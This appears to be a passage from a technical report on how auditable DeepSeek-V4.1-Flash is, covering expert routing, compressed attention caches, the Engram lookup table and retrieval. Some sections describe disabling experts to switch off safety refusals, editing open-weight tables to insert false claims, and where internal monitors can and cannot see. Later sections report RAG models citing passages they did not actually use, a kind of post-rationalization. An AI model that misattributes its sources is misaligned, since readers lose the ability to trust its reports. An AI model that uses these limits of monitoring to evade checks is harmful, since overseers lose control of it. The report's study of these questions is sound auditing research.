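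Lasy and colleagues also ran the labelling method from Herbst and colleagues, which scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Much of the drop from 0.8 comes from a harder test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so a useless description that matched every passage would catch every positive, be right half the time and score 0.67. Only 15% of passages in the newer test were positive, so the same description would score 0.26. The scorer was also stricter about what counted as a match. But a difference in scoring scale can't explain why 19% of the descriptions on OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero. The new method, which describes an expert as a combination of SAE features, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE.

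Herbst and colleagues had hoped that labelling whole experts would let researchers do without SAEs, but these results suggest that researchers still need them. One SAE with 131,072 features for each of V4.1-Flash's 40 layers would make 54 billion weights in total. Training them all on 100 million tokens, the amount Lasy and colleagues used for OLMoE, would take less than 0.001 per cent of the compute used to train V4.1-Flash.

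Adding the experts' outputs together can also make a layer harder to read, because features that stay apart inside the experts can mix again in the sum. V4.1-Flash adds seven outputs this way. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and measured how readable each number in an MLP layer's output was. A language model described each number from passages where it was large, then tested the description on new passages. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard mixture of experts 0.268. The comparison is imperfect because the mixture had 3.5 times as many parameters and predicted text noticeably better, but its output was no easier to read.

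These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers examined different parts of the architecture. Neurons inside an expert may be fairly easy to interpret even though the router sends that expert tokens from many unrelated topics and the layer combines its output with those of six other experts.

### Following a token through the layers

Whether routing reveals anything about a whole text depends on the level of detail examined. A router multiplies a token's list of numbers by a fixed table, so tokens with similar lists must go to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) conclude in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding those lists, which is an open problem in dense models too. Across 30 competition maths problems, written solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only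 about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems.

The most surprising result is that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The routing patterns diverged only once the model began to write. To anyone monitoring routing during the prompt alone, the two unrelated texts would have looked the same.

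Ye and colleagues found much more structure by tracking single tokens. They recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that followed the same path. "Overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea. In another model, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python code. So an expert that has many functions can still be part of a path with a clear meaning.

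To find the source of this structure, Ye and colleagues split each token's list into a part that affects the router and a part that does not. Groups based on the first part contained 4.3 different tokens in every ten examples, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the second part, which mostly repeated one word. The split is exact for any router that works by multiplication. In V4.1-Flash, the part that affects the router would have at most 384 of 5,120 dimensions. However, paths may be harder to use in that model because each token uses six experts per layer from a much larger set, so two tokens will seldom match at every step.

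A complete record of the path would at least be small, at 270 bytes per generated token. The model chooses six experts in each of 40 layers, or 240 per token, and identifying one of 384 experts takes 9 bits. Wang and colleagues cite security research showing that expert choices can reveal what a user has typed, so the record would be useful to an overseer but dangerous if an attacker obtained it.

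Developers can also try to steer a model by adjusting its experts, and so can anyone else if the weights are open. Ternovtsii (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, pushed a model towards an expert associated with time and raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Suppressing a geographical expert cut the probability of geographical words by 23%. The experts in that study were much simpler than DeepSeek's, though similar steering worked with ordinary routers. Lasy and colleagues describe other work in which disabling a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on and off. They point out that an expert involved in refusals may also do many other things, so removing it could damage unrelated abilities.

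A familiar tool for measuring an expert's contribution to a word must be modified to work on V4.1-Flash. The tool, which Herbst and colleagues used, relies on layers only adding to a token's list. DeepSeek's recent models instead keep four such lists side by side and remix them at every layer. The remixing nearly preserves the total of the four lists, according to the earlier technical report *DeepSeek-V4* by DeepSeek (2026). Researchers can therefore still trace each layer's contribution through the sum, but only if they also record the mixing numbers for each token.

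### How the compressed attention works

Each layer of V4.1-Flash keeps an ordinary KV cache only for the 128 most recent tokens. For earlier tokens, all layers except the first two use a compressed global cache.

The first saving is to merge neighbouring tokens. In the first 20 layers, which DeepSeek calls the encoder, each cache entry combines two tokens:

entry = (weight₁ × content₁) + (weight₂ × content₂).

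The content is a list of 512 numbers, and each position in the list has its own pair of weights, which add up to one. If two tokens have the values 2 and 4 in some position, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the entry stores 2.5 there. The other 20 layers, which form the decoder, keep one entry per token. V4 merged more tokens per entry, 4 in some layers and 128 in others.

A layer does not read all these entries. An extra component called the indexer forms 32 short queries from the current token and compares them with a small key for each entry. The entry's score is

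score = Σ weight × max(0, query · key), summed over the 32 queries.

If there were only two queries, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, an entry that matched the first at 2 and the second at −1 would score 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, because negative matches count as zero. The layer keeps the 512 highest-scoring entries and applies ordinary attention to them and to the recent tokens.

Layers also share caches and selections of cache entries, so 38 layers use only four caches and eight selections. The 18 encoder layers with a global cache form three groups of six. The first layer in each group builds the cache and selects 512 entries, and the other five reuse both. All 20 decoder layers share a single cache, which the model computes from the encoder's final output. They form five groups of four, and the first layer in each group makes a new selection for the group. The first decoder layer searches the whole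 context and shortlists up to 16,384 positions, and the first layers of the later groups search only those.

These changes almost eliminate the growth in attention compute as the context gets longer. Total compute per generated token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

### Where 890 bytes come from

DeepSeek stores each of the 512 numbers in a cache entry in 4 bits, which allows only 15 different values, from −6 to 6. Every 16 numbers share a scale that stretches or shrinks this range. With a scale of 0.5, for instance, 1.3 is divided by 0.5 to give 2.6, which rounds to 3, the nearest permitted value, so the cache stores the equivalent of 1.5. DeepSeek applied this rounding during the later stages of training and reports only a marginal loss of performance. It kept 8 bits per number for the 128 most recent tokens, which were more sensitive to rounding.

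An entry therefore takes 256 bytes for its content and 32 for the scales. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes if it uses the standard 4-bit format, for a total of 356. An encoder entry covers two tokens, so three encoder caches and one decoder cache come to

3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token,

which is exactly the figure that DeepSeek gives. The same arithmetic shows how large the cache would be without each saving:

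| Design | Bytes per token | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.89 GB |
| V4.1-Flash without merged tokens | 1,424 | 1.4 GB |
| V4.1-Flash with 8-bit entries | about 1,450 | 1.5 GB |
| V4.1-Flash with a separate cache for each layer | 10,324 | 10.3 GB |
| V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 389,000 | 389 GB |

The cache for a million-token conversation with DeepSeek-V1 would have filled five 80-gigabyte chips. With V4.1-Flash, one such chip could hold the caches for about 90 conversations of that length, if it held nothing else. The smaller cache does not come from a smaller model, since V4.1-Flash is nearly twice the size of V4-Flash.

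Sharing between layers shrinks the cache almost twelvefold, while merging tokens shrinks it by a factor of only 1.6. This is good for anyone who wants to inspect the model, since merging is the step that obscures which token the model attended to.

DeepSeek keeps global caches on disk for at least 72 hours. In November, some free users found their long conversations blocked after 72 hours. This may be a coincidence, but it would be consistent with DeepSeek rationing stored caches.

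### What an attention map can still show

DeepSeek measured how these savings affect answer quality, but their effect on attention maps, which chart how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, is inferred from the equations.

In the decoder, the attention map keeps its full detail because each entry corresponds to one token. In the encoder, a weight of 0.3 on an entry could reflect either of two neighbouring words. Because the entry is a simple sum, a researcher can largely separate the two by running the model again and recording the merging weights. The only obstacle is the 4-bit rounding, which hides nothing about what the model used because the layers read the rounded entry.

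The problem was worse in V4. In *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, Liu and Li (2026) adapted the model to test several possible continuations at once, but its cache no longer matched the text token by token. Continuations that shared a beginning produced different compressed entries after they split, so they had to keep each version in temporary storage until the model had selected one. Because an entry can cover up to 128 tokens, a map of those layers can locate a paragraph but hardly a single word.

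Sharing caches may even make some investigations easier. Each layer still computes its own attention weights, so there are as many attention maps as before, but all 20 decoder layers read the same stored version of each distant token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own version. In the circuit that completes "Harry" with "Potter", for example, one attention head tags a token and a later head searches for the tag. The search works over a long distance only if the tag is in a cache, and V4.1-Flash writes its global caches at only four points. A researcher therefore has fewer possible routes to check, although information can still travel in short hops through the windows of recent tokens.

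The decoder's single cache is also a natural place for a monitor, because any information the decoder gets directly from distant text must pass through it. But the model halves the computation needed to read a prompt by running the decoder only on the last 128 tokens. Earlier prompt tokens never pass through the later 20 layers, so a monitor of internal activity in those layers would have nothing to read for most of a long document. It would have to rely on the encoder or wait until the model starts generating text.

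### The selection as a record

The indexer produces a list of the entries that each group of layers reads. Eight selections of 512 entries make 4,096 positions per generated token, which take up about 10 kilobytes. A full attention map for one generated token over a million tokens of context, with 38 layers and 64 heads in each, would contain 2.4 billion numbers. Saving every map for a long answer would be impractical, but every selection for a 10,000-token answer could be saved in about 100 megabytes.

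An entry left off the list contributes nothing to that layer's global attention, whereas a standard transformer gives every earlier token some weight, however small. Suppose a lawyer asks the model whether a long contract allows early termination, and the answer misses a clause on page 400. The record would show whether the decoder ever fetched the clause while writing the answer, which tells us whether the search failed or the model used the clause incorrectly after fetching it.

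The record cannot prove that a passage had no influence. While reading the contract, the encoder may have carried information from page 400 into the tokens of a later summary, and the decoder may have fetched those tokens. Selection also doesn't prove that an entry mattered, because a layer can fetch 512 entries and give almost all its attention to three. The scores don't show why an entry scored high or low.

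*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which produces a record that people can read directly. Long documents were divided into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens, and models were instructed to write down which chunk to read next. The software then hid the other chunks until the model named another. The model's statement is more trustworthy than an ordinary explanation because it determines what the model can see. Google's Gemma-4-31B read 46% fewer tokens per answer, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B read 20% fewer, and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. However, a chunk is far coarser than an indexer entry, and the model can still use anything it has already copied into its answer.

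One of V4.1-Flash's methods for saving compute makes the model harder to audit. When a user returns to a conversation, the server usually has the global cache but may have lost the detailed record of recent tokens. Reconstructing that record exactly would require the encoder to reprocess thousands of tokens. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 and accepts an approximation, which it found barely affects the answers. But the model's activations then depend on where the cached part of the conversation ended. An auditor who runs the same text through the same weights may get slightly different activations than in the original conversation, and a different word where two were almost equally likely. To repeat the run faithfully, the auditor would also need the server's log of what it had cached.

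## Engram, a lookup table inside the model

The Engram table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 196 billion parameters as learned vectors. The model looks these up using the last few words of the text, which takes almost no calculation. DeepSeek and Peking University published the design in January 2026. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on rebuilding names and stock phrases that a table could supply in one step.

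The Engram paper uses the example "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier research had a model describe its internal representation of the final token, "Wales", after each layer. After two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By the fifth, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and it didn't identify Diana until the sixth. The model repeats this work every time her name comes up.

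### How a lookup works

V4.1-Flash consults Engram in its second and fifteenth layers. Each time, the model does the following:

1. It gives tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters the same identifier. This step shrank a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23% in the original paper.
2. It takes the last two, three and four tokens as three separate phrases. The original design stopped at three tokens.
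3. It hashes each phrase, which means that a fixed formula turns the phrase into a row number. Eight formulas, each with its own table of about 16 million rows, give 24 rows in all.
4. It fetches 256 numbers from each row and joins them into one list, *e*.
5. It converts *e* into a key and a value, scales the value by a gate between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the token's own list of numbers.

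The gate compares the retrieved key with the context:

gate = σ(norm(*h*) · norm(*k*) / √*d*)

Here *h* is the token's current list of *d* numbers, *k* is the key, norm rescales a list to a standard size, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Apart from some learned scaling, the part in brackets is √*d* times the cosine of the angle between *h* and *k*. V4.1-Flash has 5,120 numbers per token, so a cosine of 0.03 sets the gate to 0.90 and −0.03 sets it to 0.10. Unrelated lists have a cosine near 0, which gives a gate near 0.5. To shut out an irrelevant entry, the model must learn to give it a key whose cosine with *h* is slightly negative.

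Suppose each word in "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one token, as is the comma. At "Wales", the model looks up three phrases: "of wales", "princess of wales" and ", princess of wales". None includes "Diana", so the table can supply the title, but the model still needs attention to identify the person. The model also looks up the same rows for Catherine, Princess of Wales, and for any London pub of that name, in which case the gate should close.

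Cheng and colleagues plotted gate values and found that some gates opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But their model has eight gates per token, and they chose to show the ones that best matched this pattern. Others had no pattern that a person could interpret.

### How much table to build

To find the best size for the table, Cheng and colleagues held a model's total parameters and compute per token fixed, and moved some of the idle parameters, the ones a given token does not use, from experts to the table. The best models had 20 to 25% of their idle parameters in the table. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, so the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average. Even with 60% of the idle parameters in the table, the model did about as well as one with no table. V4.1-Flash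 has about 27% of its idle parameters in Engram, close to the range that worked best.

The researchers then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. The first two in this comparison have 26.7 billion total parameters each, while the third has a bigger table and 39.5 billion total parameters.

| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
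| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

When the models were the same size, adding the table improved reasoning scores the most and trivia scores the least. Trivia should have gained the most if the table mainly added facts, so the result fits the idea that the table frees the early layers for other work. Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity and found that the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it.

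### Ordinary memory instead of chip memory

Row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can fetch the rows before the layer uses them. The table can therefore be stored in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on an AI chip. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a 100-billion-parameter table on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China. Generation slowed by 1.9% for a dense 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

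In V4.1-Flash, each number in the table takes one byte, so the table fills 196 gigabytes, more than two 80-gigabyte chips can hold. But a token needs only 48 rows from the two layers, or about 12 kilobytes. This reduces GPU memory use mainly in serving, since DeepSeek splits the table across GPUs for training and keeps it in GPU memory when the model generates text for reinforcement learning.

Engram suits a company short of chip memory better than any other part of V4.1-Flash, but similar tables also appeal to companies with plenty of it. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which was partly done at Meta, builds on a design from Google's Gemma 3n, which stores a table with one row per token in ordinary memory. *STAPLE* (Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with researchers from Amazon, added such tables to a model that someone else had already trained. With most of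 the table in ordinary memory and a batch of 64 requests, generation slowed by at most 1.5%. Adding tables to an existing model could help a developer who can't afford to train one from scratch, though this doesn't show that scarcity produced the idea.

### Where the facts are

The strongest evidence that Engram stores facts comes from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues suppressed only the table's output in a trained model. The model kept just 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. The researchers concluded that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

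They also caution that removing the table puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which can itself do damage. The size of the drop suggests that this matters. TriviaQA fell to 29% of its original score. If the original score was 50.7, that of the 26.7-billion-parameter model, about 15 points remained. That is less than half of the 33.0 scored by a dense 4-billion-parameter model that never had a table. Either the rest of the network stored very few facts because the table held them, or removing the table kept the network from recalling facts it did store.

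Switching Engram off can be a misleading test of how much a model relies on what the table stores. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to an image generator. Switching it off after training ruined the pictures, raising an error score from 4.9 to 115. But when they trained the generator from the start with a table of fixed random noise, the score was only 0.10 higher than with a learned table, so the generator depended much more on the extra pathway than on the table's contents.

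Text may differ from images, since names and idioms recur more exactly than image patches. Cheng and colleagues also found that loss kept falling steadily as they added rows to the table. Training a language model with a noise table and testing its recall of facts would show whether text is different. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues already suggests that the table mostly changes where a model stores facts. The model with no table scored almost as well on trivia, so its experts must have stored nearly the same knowledge.

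A model can also learn to ignore its table. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) describes two language models that he built alone, each with an Engram-style table. During training, the gates in both models nearly closed, averaging 0.0031 or less. Deleting the larger model's table of 1.77 billion parameters changed the model's loss by less than 0.001, and Vollmer released both models without their tables.

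Vollmer blames earlier layers that already combined neighbouring tokens, and noise from phrases that shared rows. Shared rows can't be the whole explanation, because V4.1-Flash has about six times as many training tokens for each table row. The gate may have mattered more. Vollmer's gate had a learned offset, absent from the original formula, that could close it for every phrase at once. Either way, an auditor who finds a table in a model's architecture can't assume that it stores anything the model uses.

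### Reading a row

Anyone with the text and Engram's hashing formulas can work out exactly which rows the model looked up, without running the model or seeing the server's logs. Auditors cannot reconstruct expert routing this way.

But each row contains 256 learned numbers, whereas a system that retrieves documents gives the auditor sentences to read. Most rows also serve several phrases. A normalised vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens allows nearly 10 billion two-token phrases, or about 600 for each of 16 million rows. Most of those phrases never occur in real text, but there are far more possible phrases of three and four tokens. *TF-Engram* (2026) warns that when unrelated phrases share a row, the row can become an ambiguous mixture. The eight formulas reduce this problem for the model, because two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share one in the other seven, but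 they don't make any single row easier to read.

Researchers can still measure what each row contributes, for example separating the contribution of "of wales" from that of "princess of wales", because the value is a sum with one part for every row and the gate multiplies every part by the same amount. This works better in V4.1-Flash than in the original design, which also blended the results from neighbouring tokens. DeepSeek dropped the blending because the small gain did not justify complicating its serving software, and this simplification for efficiency also made the model slightly easier to inspect.

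It may be possible to give common phrases their own rows with little downside. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) did this for the 100,000 most frequent phrases of each length in a small model. The loss was 4.4799 with private rows and 4.4809 with shared ones, a difference well within the noise, but the model with private rows processed tokens about 11% more slowly. The private rows covered 55% of lookups for two-token phrases and 23% for three-token ones, so rare names, which an auditor might care about most, would still share rows.

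Lin also found a reason to distrust gate values. Early in training, the gates learned to favour frequent phrases, and they kept doing so even after the model became better at predicting text after rare ones. An open gate shows that the model added an entry, but the entry may not have improved the prediction.

### Editing the table

Researchers have had more success editing these tables than reading them. In STEM, where no two tokens share a row, Sadhukhan and colleagues left the word "Spain" in a prompt but replaced its rows with those for "Germany". Asked for the capital, the model wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. The edit made the model respond as if it had read the name of another country, but it didn't correct a fact about Spain, and the researchers showed only a handful of examples.

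In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to change individual facts, such as who employs a person called Alex. This is difficult because the rows belong to phrases rather than facts. "The employer of Alex" and "Alex works for" can use different rows, and a row for "of Alex" is also used in sentences unrelated to his job.

Their method first generates several wordings of the fact and finds a change to the looked-up vector that makes the model give the new answer for all of them. It then spreads this change over the rows by minimising

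Σ (change achieved − change wanted)² + Σ λ × (change to row)²,

where the first sum runs over wordings and the second over rows. The penalty λ is larger for short or common phrases. Suppose that two wordings share one common row with λ = 1, and that each also uses a rare row with λ = 0.1. If both need a change of 1, the common row moves by 0.15 and each rare row by 0.77. Each wording gets 0.92 of the change it needs, and most of it goes where few other sentences will meet it.

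Cai and colleagues made 2,000 such edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with a phrase table. The model then gave the new answer 99.5% of the time for the edited wording and 97.0% of the time for paraphrases it had not seen. Its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2. With the best method for editing the experts instead, the model gave the new answer 99.1% of the time for the edited wording but only 67.1% for paraphrases, and its score on unrelated facts fell to 63.5. By this measure, a developer can control facts far more precisely through the table than through the rest of the network.

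The remaining errors show the limits of looking up facts by phrase. About 2% of the paraphrases used none of the edited rows, and these accounted for half of the paraphrase failures. More than 92% of the new mistakes on unrelated questions involved an edited row.

The edits also worked better when the model reasoned in writing. On questions that required several facts in sequence, the edited model was nearly three times as accurate as the next best model when it wrote out its reasoning, but no better than an ordinary fine-tuned model when it had to answer immediately. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out the intermediate steps produces the phrases that trigger the edited rows. A developer who shortens written reasoning to save compute might therefore make such edits less effective.

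LongCat-Flash-Lite adds its table entries directly, without Engram's gate. V4.1-Flash might close its gate on an edited entry that clashes with the context, so the results may not apply to V4.1-Flash.

Successful edits also don't prove that the old facts were in the table. When Cai and colleagues disabled the changes to the edited rows, the model again preferred the original answers. That would happen if the original facts were in those rows, but also if they were elsewhere in the network and the edit only overrode them. A developer who edits the table to remove dangerous or private information therefore can't be sure that the information is gone.

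Cai and colleagues warn that the same method can insert false claims, and anyone can edit and republish a copy of a model with open weights. An auditor who has the original could compare the two tables row by row, then hash a large collection of phrases to see which ones use the altered rows. This would show that someone had changed what the model associates with "of Alex", but the auditor would still have to prompt the model to find out what it now outputs about him.

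## Retrieval and knowledge graphs

Like Engram, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps knowledge outside a model's main weights, but in readable documents instead of rows of numbers. A knowledge graph breaks documents into single facts, each linking two named things. Both let a small model look up information missing from its weights, which should appeal to a developer short of compute, and both seem to make answers traceable.

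### From a library to an answer

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, built a fairly typical RAG system, which works as follows:

1. **Split.** Software cuts the library into overlapping passages of 900 tokens.
2. **Index.** An embedding model turns each passage into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The index compresses each list to 128 bytes.
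3. **Search.** The same embedding model turns the question into a list, and the index returns the five passages whose lists match it best. The measure of a match is the cosine of the angle between two lists, much as in Engram's gate.
4. **Insert.** Software places the five passages in front of the question.
5. **Answer.** The language model reads the passages and the question, and writes a reply. Many systems also instruct it to cite a passage after each sentence.

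The language model's weights stay the same throughout, so a developer can add retrieval to a model that someone else trained.

### A larger library instead of a larger model

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known early claim about savings from retrieval. It describes RETRO, a model from Google's DeepMind that retrieves from a database of 2 trillion tokens. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a standard collection of text, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. For each chunk of 64 tokens, it fetched similar text and read it through extra attention layers instead of inserting it into the prompt. Retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, although part of the gain came from copying database text that overlapped with the test text.

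Savings were smaller in later measurements. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), Fang, Voice and colleagues trained models with five compute budgets and then let them search the same datasets they had trained on. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a model without retrieval would have needed 4.9 times as much pretraining compute, on average, to match the same model with retrieval. This multiple peaked at 7.2 for a model trained with 1.9 × 10²² FLOPs and fell to 2.9 at 7.3 × 10²³. Frontier models use far more compute than that, so retrieval may save them proportionally less.

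Retrieval helped with more than facts. It improved results as much as using 6.2 times the compute on science and maths questions, but only as much as using 2.5 times the compute on humanities questions. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional text may also give the model more room to process the question.

A developer can also improve a small model's answers by giving it more documents to search. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models access to between 22 million and 264 million web pages. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the models' answers to real Google queries matched the correct ones.

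| Model size (parameters) | 22 million pages | 44 million pages | 264 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25.4 | 29.9 | 35.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 33.4 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| 8 billion | 42.4 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| 14 billion | 44.3 | 47.0 | 50.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter model with 44 million pages outscored the 8-billion-parameter model with 22 million. The larger model can regain the lead if it is given the same pages, but the gap between the 4-billion and 14-billion models shrank from 4.0 points to 2.5 as the library grew. Adding pages did less to make up for size in very small models. Even with all 264 million pages, the smallest model scored below the 4-billion model with 22 million.

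Singh and colleagues found a similar limit in models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but it improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in large ones. With retrieval, a small model can assign much more probability to the right answer and still assign more to a wrong one.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports a far worse result. Given passages containing the correct answer, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong on its own. It also got wrong 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. But *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found nearly the opposite with the same model. Its accuracy on harmless questions rose from 3.6% to 82.4% when one of the documents contained the answer.

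Part of the difference comes from scoring. Pandey required the exact wording of the answer, and a looser standard would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The choice of passages probably matters more. Pandey's library was a 2% sample of Wikipedia, and software searched it for any passage containing the words of the answer. It found one for 756 of 1,000 questions, far more than such a small sample could plausibly answer. If the answer is "Canada", thousands of passages contain the word without answering the question, and a good model should ignore them.

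*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, found that small models with well-designed retrieval performed almost as well as larger systems on questions that called for cited evidence. Model size still mattered for complex reasoning, and the system did worse when its library was a poor match for the field.

### The cost of reading

Searching the library takes far less compute than running the model. Ning and colleagues estimate about 7 million FLOPs for a search, compared with 6 trillion for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to process a 2,048-token prompt and write a 64-token answer. Processing the prompt accounts for about 97% of those 6 trillion, by the rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token.

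Singh and colleagues also counted the compute needed to prepare the library. Their embedding model has 8 billion parameters, so indexing 20 billion tokens took 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is about a quarter of the compute they used to pretrain their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Each question adds about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, nearly all of it for reading the retrieved passages. After 45 million questions, this added compute would equal the compute used for pretraining.

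Whether retrieval saves compute therefore depends on how many people use the model. Suppose that retrieval improves the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, as much as tripling its pretraining compute would. Retrieval then saves the developer 9.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. But reading five passages adds 4,500 tokens to each question, or 7.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which cancels the saving after about 13 billion questions. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would reach that total in a little over four months. Retrieval therefore suits a hospital or a start-up with few users better than a company like DeepSeek, which ran short of compute for serving its customers.

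Long prompts make the problem worse. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) measured a Mistral model on prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. Time and energy each had one component proportional to the prompt's length and another proportional to the square of that length. Many published estimates treat the energy used to read the prompt as negligible. That may be reasonable for one question and five short passages, but it is less so for an AI agent that sends the same documents back to the model at every step of a long task.

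Retrieval takes much less compute than giving the model everything. If a hospital's drug manual runs to 100,000 tokens, reading all of it takes the 8-billion-parameter model about 22 times as much compute as reading five passages, and more once attention is counted. But *Retrieval from Within* (2026) points out that a standard RAG system processes the retrieved text from scratch for every question. A developer could instead store the KV cache of every passage, but at 131 kilobytes per token, the caches for a 20-billion-token library would fill 2.6 petabytes, while the text itself takes up at most 80 gigabytes.

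There is little sign that scarcity produced RAG. RETRO came from one of the best-supplied laboratories in the world, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser list benefits that even a developer with unlimited compute would want: retrieval reduces fabricated answers, gives the model access to a company's private documents and keeps its information current without retraining.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

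Even when page 12 confirms the pharmacist's maximum dose, the model may have produced the figure from its training and then searched for a page that matched.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to make the statement. A reader who checks page 12 can tell whether the document supports the statement, but not whether it helped cause it.

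The researchers looked for unfaithful citations in Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens, onto the end of a different passage and asked again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably matching words.

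The model repeated its original statement in 63 to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison that the original lacked:

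unfaithful share = (citations with the phrase added) − (citations without it).

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

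When they altered a relevant but uncited passage, the unfaithful share was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but Khan and Bhuyan used a different model, prompt and way of counting, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these differences. The rates also differ so much between Wikipedia and web pages that a developer shouldn't quote a single rate as a property of a model.

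The added comparison revealed a problem with one version of the test. In that version, the researchers chose passages that the model already cited for another sentence, so it cited them 100% of the time without the added phrase. With the phrase, it cited them somewhere in the answer 79 to 90% of the time, so the phrase did not raise the rate. Counting only citations attached to the relevant statement, as Wallat and colleagues say they did, lowered the share to between 11 and 20%.

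Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web pages. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The rewards depended on the answers and, for one agent, on the search steps, so citing the wrong passage did not lower an agent's reward.

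These results can be read more charitably, because the altered passage does contain the words of the answer once the researchers have added the phrase. A model told to use only the passages might reasonably cite it. But the test misses some unfaithful citations, since a model that answers from memory and then cites the best supporting passage will pass.

A more direct check is to change the fact itself. An auditor could replace 40 mg with 30 mg on a copy of page 12 and ask the pharmacist's question again. If the model still answers 40 mg and cites page 12, the figure came from somewhere else. The check takes one more run of the model per citation, which is practical for a sample but doubles the compute if a hospital wants every answer checked.

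### What an editor can correct or delete

Even when citations are unfaithful, the library is readable. An auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals to look up who wrote a page and when, search for everything the system could have retrieved about a drug, or compare the library before and after an update.

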